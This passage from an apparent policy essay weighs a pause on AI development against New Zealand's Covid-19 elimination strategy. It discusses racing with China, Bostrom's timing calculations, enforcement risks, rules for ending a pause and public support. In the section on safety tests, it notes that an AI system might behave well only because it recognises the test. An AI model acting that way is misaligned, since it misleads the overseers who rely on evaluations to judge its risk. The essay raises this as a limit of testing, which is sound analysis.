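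China is the harder problem. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as its lead allowed.

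The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country would "empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes this argument and adds that the institute pointed to the $53 billion that Alibaba's chief executive had announced for a plan to reach superintelligence. The objection is strong against a long American pause that China ignores, but Lifland's plan addresses it by ending the pause in that case.

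Even a successful agreement might not last. In the main case of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a joint pause, but less than six months two years later, because computing power keeps growing. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, but the agreement is sustainable for about 19, or 25 if the two sides match each other's safety research. New Zealand faced a similar problem when faster-spreading variants made elimination harder to maintain.

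### What waiting costs people alive today

Unlike keeping out a virus, pausing AI could delay cures for diseases, so its cost grows with how useful AI turns out to be.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose a superintelligence would have saved all of them. A year's delay would then benefit people alive today only if it reduced the chance of AI killing everybody by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If the superintelligence would have saved one in ten, the threshold would be less than 0.08 points. A delay of two or three days would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.005 points, even if the superintelligence would have prevented every death.

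Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his work on human extinction, makes a much fuller calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and stops ageing. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x must be below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

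That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. At his assumed death rate of one in 40 a year, 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so their deaths offset 1.25 points of the gain. After nine years the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would lower it by 1.9 points, but deaths would offset 2.0 points, so launching is better than waiting. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is under ten years, and when the initial risk is low it is usually zero.

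Bostrom exaggerates the harm of waiting by using too high a death rate. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about one in 130. The actual rate is lower because much of the world's population is young. With a realistic death rate that rises as people now alive grow older, the best wait in this example is roughly 15 years.

He also concludes that developers should often move quickly until they have a system ready to launch, then pause for a few months or years. He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the finished system. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb gave nearly the opposite advice for epidemics, which was to act at the start.

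A late pause works only if developers recognise when to stop and can do so. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. If AI research then accelerates sharply, a government might have only weeks to agree on a pause that would take years to negotiate in calmer conditions. But preparing early and pausing late are compatible, and the employees' letter would support both.

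In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objected to Bostrom's premises because Bostrom counted only people alive today, considered mainly their well-being instead of what they want, and left out consent. Häggström thought most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

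Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future generations for later work and that his results don't by themselves imply a policy. In 2003 he found that very long delays could be justified if future people count, because a year's delay then matters very little compared with losing everybody who might ever live. The ruin argument depends on the same concern for humanity's whole future, so people who share that concern have little reason to accept Bostrom's calculation, though those who reject it can.

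### Ruin by another route

A pause could also do irreversible harm, and Bostrom lists several ways it might. Governments might create a powerful system of surveillance and control to enforce the pause, and move towards totalitarian rule. An exemption for national security might shift AI development into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A temporary moratorium might become permanent, and nobody would ever receive the benefits of AI that the moratorium had delayed.

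A dictatorship that nobody could remove would count as ruin by many definitions, even if everyone survived. Pausing and racing both carry a risk of ruin, so the ruin argument can't be used to choose between them. Critics made the same objection about lockdowns, but it was weaker there because countries can recover from a depression.

Defenders of a pause answer that governments already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centres are at least as easy to find. They can add that racing concentrates power, since whoever first controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate everybody else. These are good answers as long as training the strongest models requires enormous data centres. But Bostrom warns that if chips and methods keep improving, dangerous models might eventually run on ordinary computers. Enforcing a pause would then mean monitoring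 what people do at home, so an indefinite pause threatens liberty much more than one lasting a few years.

Improvements of that kind create another danger when the pause ends, because developers could combine years of better chips and methods in a sudden jump, leaving society little time to adapt. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would reduce the danger by slowing work on new methods, but better chips would still accumulate.

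Australia, New Zealand and even China eventually lifted their pandemic restrictions, partly because people felt the harm every day and demanded change. This is some evidence that temporary restrictions need not become permanent. But officials would face much less pressure to end a pause in AI research, because patients wouldn't know to demand drugs that had never been invented.

### Using the time and knowing when to stop

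New Zealand could use the time it gained by delaying the virus to vaccinate people. No equivalent of a vaccine is known to work for AI, so the value of a pause depends on how quickly research would make AI safer.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and believes good choices can make the risk "very small". If he is right, the ruin argument's premise that the risk doesn't shrink quickly may be false. But Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligence.

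*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to decide how long to pause AI development. A pause prevents the new danger that more capable AI would create, but existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. Another month of pause is worthwhile if that month's research reduces the danger of moving ahead by more than the wait adds. Suppose the danger of moving ahead is 20%, each month of research removes a twentieth of what remains, and existing systems add 0.2 percentage points a month. The first month of research removes one point. After about 31 months, the danger of moving ahead is down to 4%, another month would remove only 0.2 points, and the pause should end.

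The rule is clear, but nobody has measured either rate for AI. Current proposals use simpler rules, and some end on a date. Amodei's wait ends after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. A date is easy to check, but AI might become safe well before it or still be dangerous afterwards.

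Other proposed restrictions would end when AI is safe enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These conditions address the danger directly, but honest officials could disagree for years about whether developers had met them, whereas a health minister could at least count how many people had received a vaccine.

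Safety tests might help, within limits. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time. If its risk stayed the same from test to test, it would pass five in a row 59% of the time. A system with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time, and one with a 50% risk only 3% of the time. Five passes would therefore be good evidence that a system's risk is not as high as 50%, but would barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A real AI system might also behave well only because it recognised the test.

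So a pause on AI would start with a worse exit plan than New Zealand's elimination policy had. Governments could still present a pause as temporary from the start, as the New Zealand Royal Commission advised for elimination.

### Would the public accept it?

Supporters of a pause argue that it would barely affect daily life. It would not close schools or keep families apart, and people could keep using the AI they already have. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

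This is probably the condition that AI policy meets best. Much of the anger about Covid-19 restrictions came from people who had lost work, schooling or the freedom to travel, and few people would lose these because a company delayed training its next model. But the poll measured a general wish, not willingness to accept slower medical progress or a fall in investment. Bostrom thinks a pause might cause a recession, which many people would feel.

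Public support for precaution can also fade. American confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, though not only because of lockdowns. If officials paused AI and nothing bad happened, people might decide the danger had been imaginary. Bostrom worries that pausing too early would make people less willing to accept a pause later, when they needed it.

Critics of emergency powers can cite Covid-19 as a warning for AI. Governments took such powers quickly, often without a plan for giving them up. New Zealand's High Court later faulted the country's lottery for quarantine places. An agency that could block AI models would affect fewer people directly, but its mistakes would be harder for the public to see.

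Amodei wants such an agency to follow a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects its judgements to be disputed, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. The experience of Covid-19 suggests that these powers should expire unless legislators renew them, so that officials have to justify each extension. Häggström's demand for consent applies to developers as well. Very few people have had any say in whether companies should build superintelligence, and a policy of letting companies continue also needs public support.

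### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that more than 30 countries support, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, serious harm may happen first.

When officials faced the same choice in January 2020, early travel limits were the better bet because they cost little and infections were growing fast. This is harder to say of a long AI pause, because nobody knows how much danger or benefit another month of progress would bring. Inexpensive preparations, such as ways to verify what rival companies and countries are doing, are much more like the early travel limits.

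The pandemic also showed that governments can gather evidence while they act, as they did when they tested passengers on evacuation flights from Wuhan. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could do something similar, and a 60-day wait would give them time to study a new model before it helped build another. METR's work at Anthropic has already changed some forecasts. The most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029. After METR published its findings, Lifland and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027.

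Better evidence didn't always lead to prompt action in 2020. British advisers took weeks to accept the fatality estimate from Ferguson's team. Governments could avoid some of that delay on AI by deciding in advance what to do if, say, evaluators reported that AI had doubled the pace of progress at a leading company. METR has already reported roughly that about Anthropic, and no American law specifies what should happen next.
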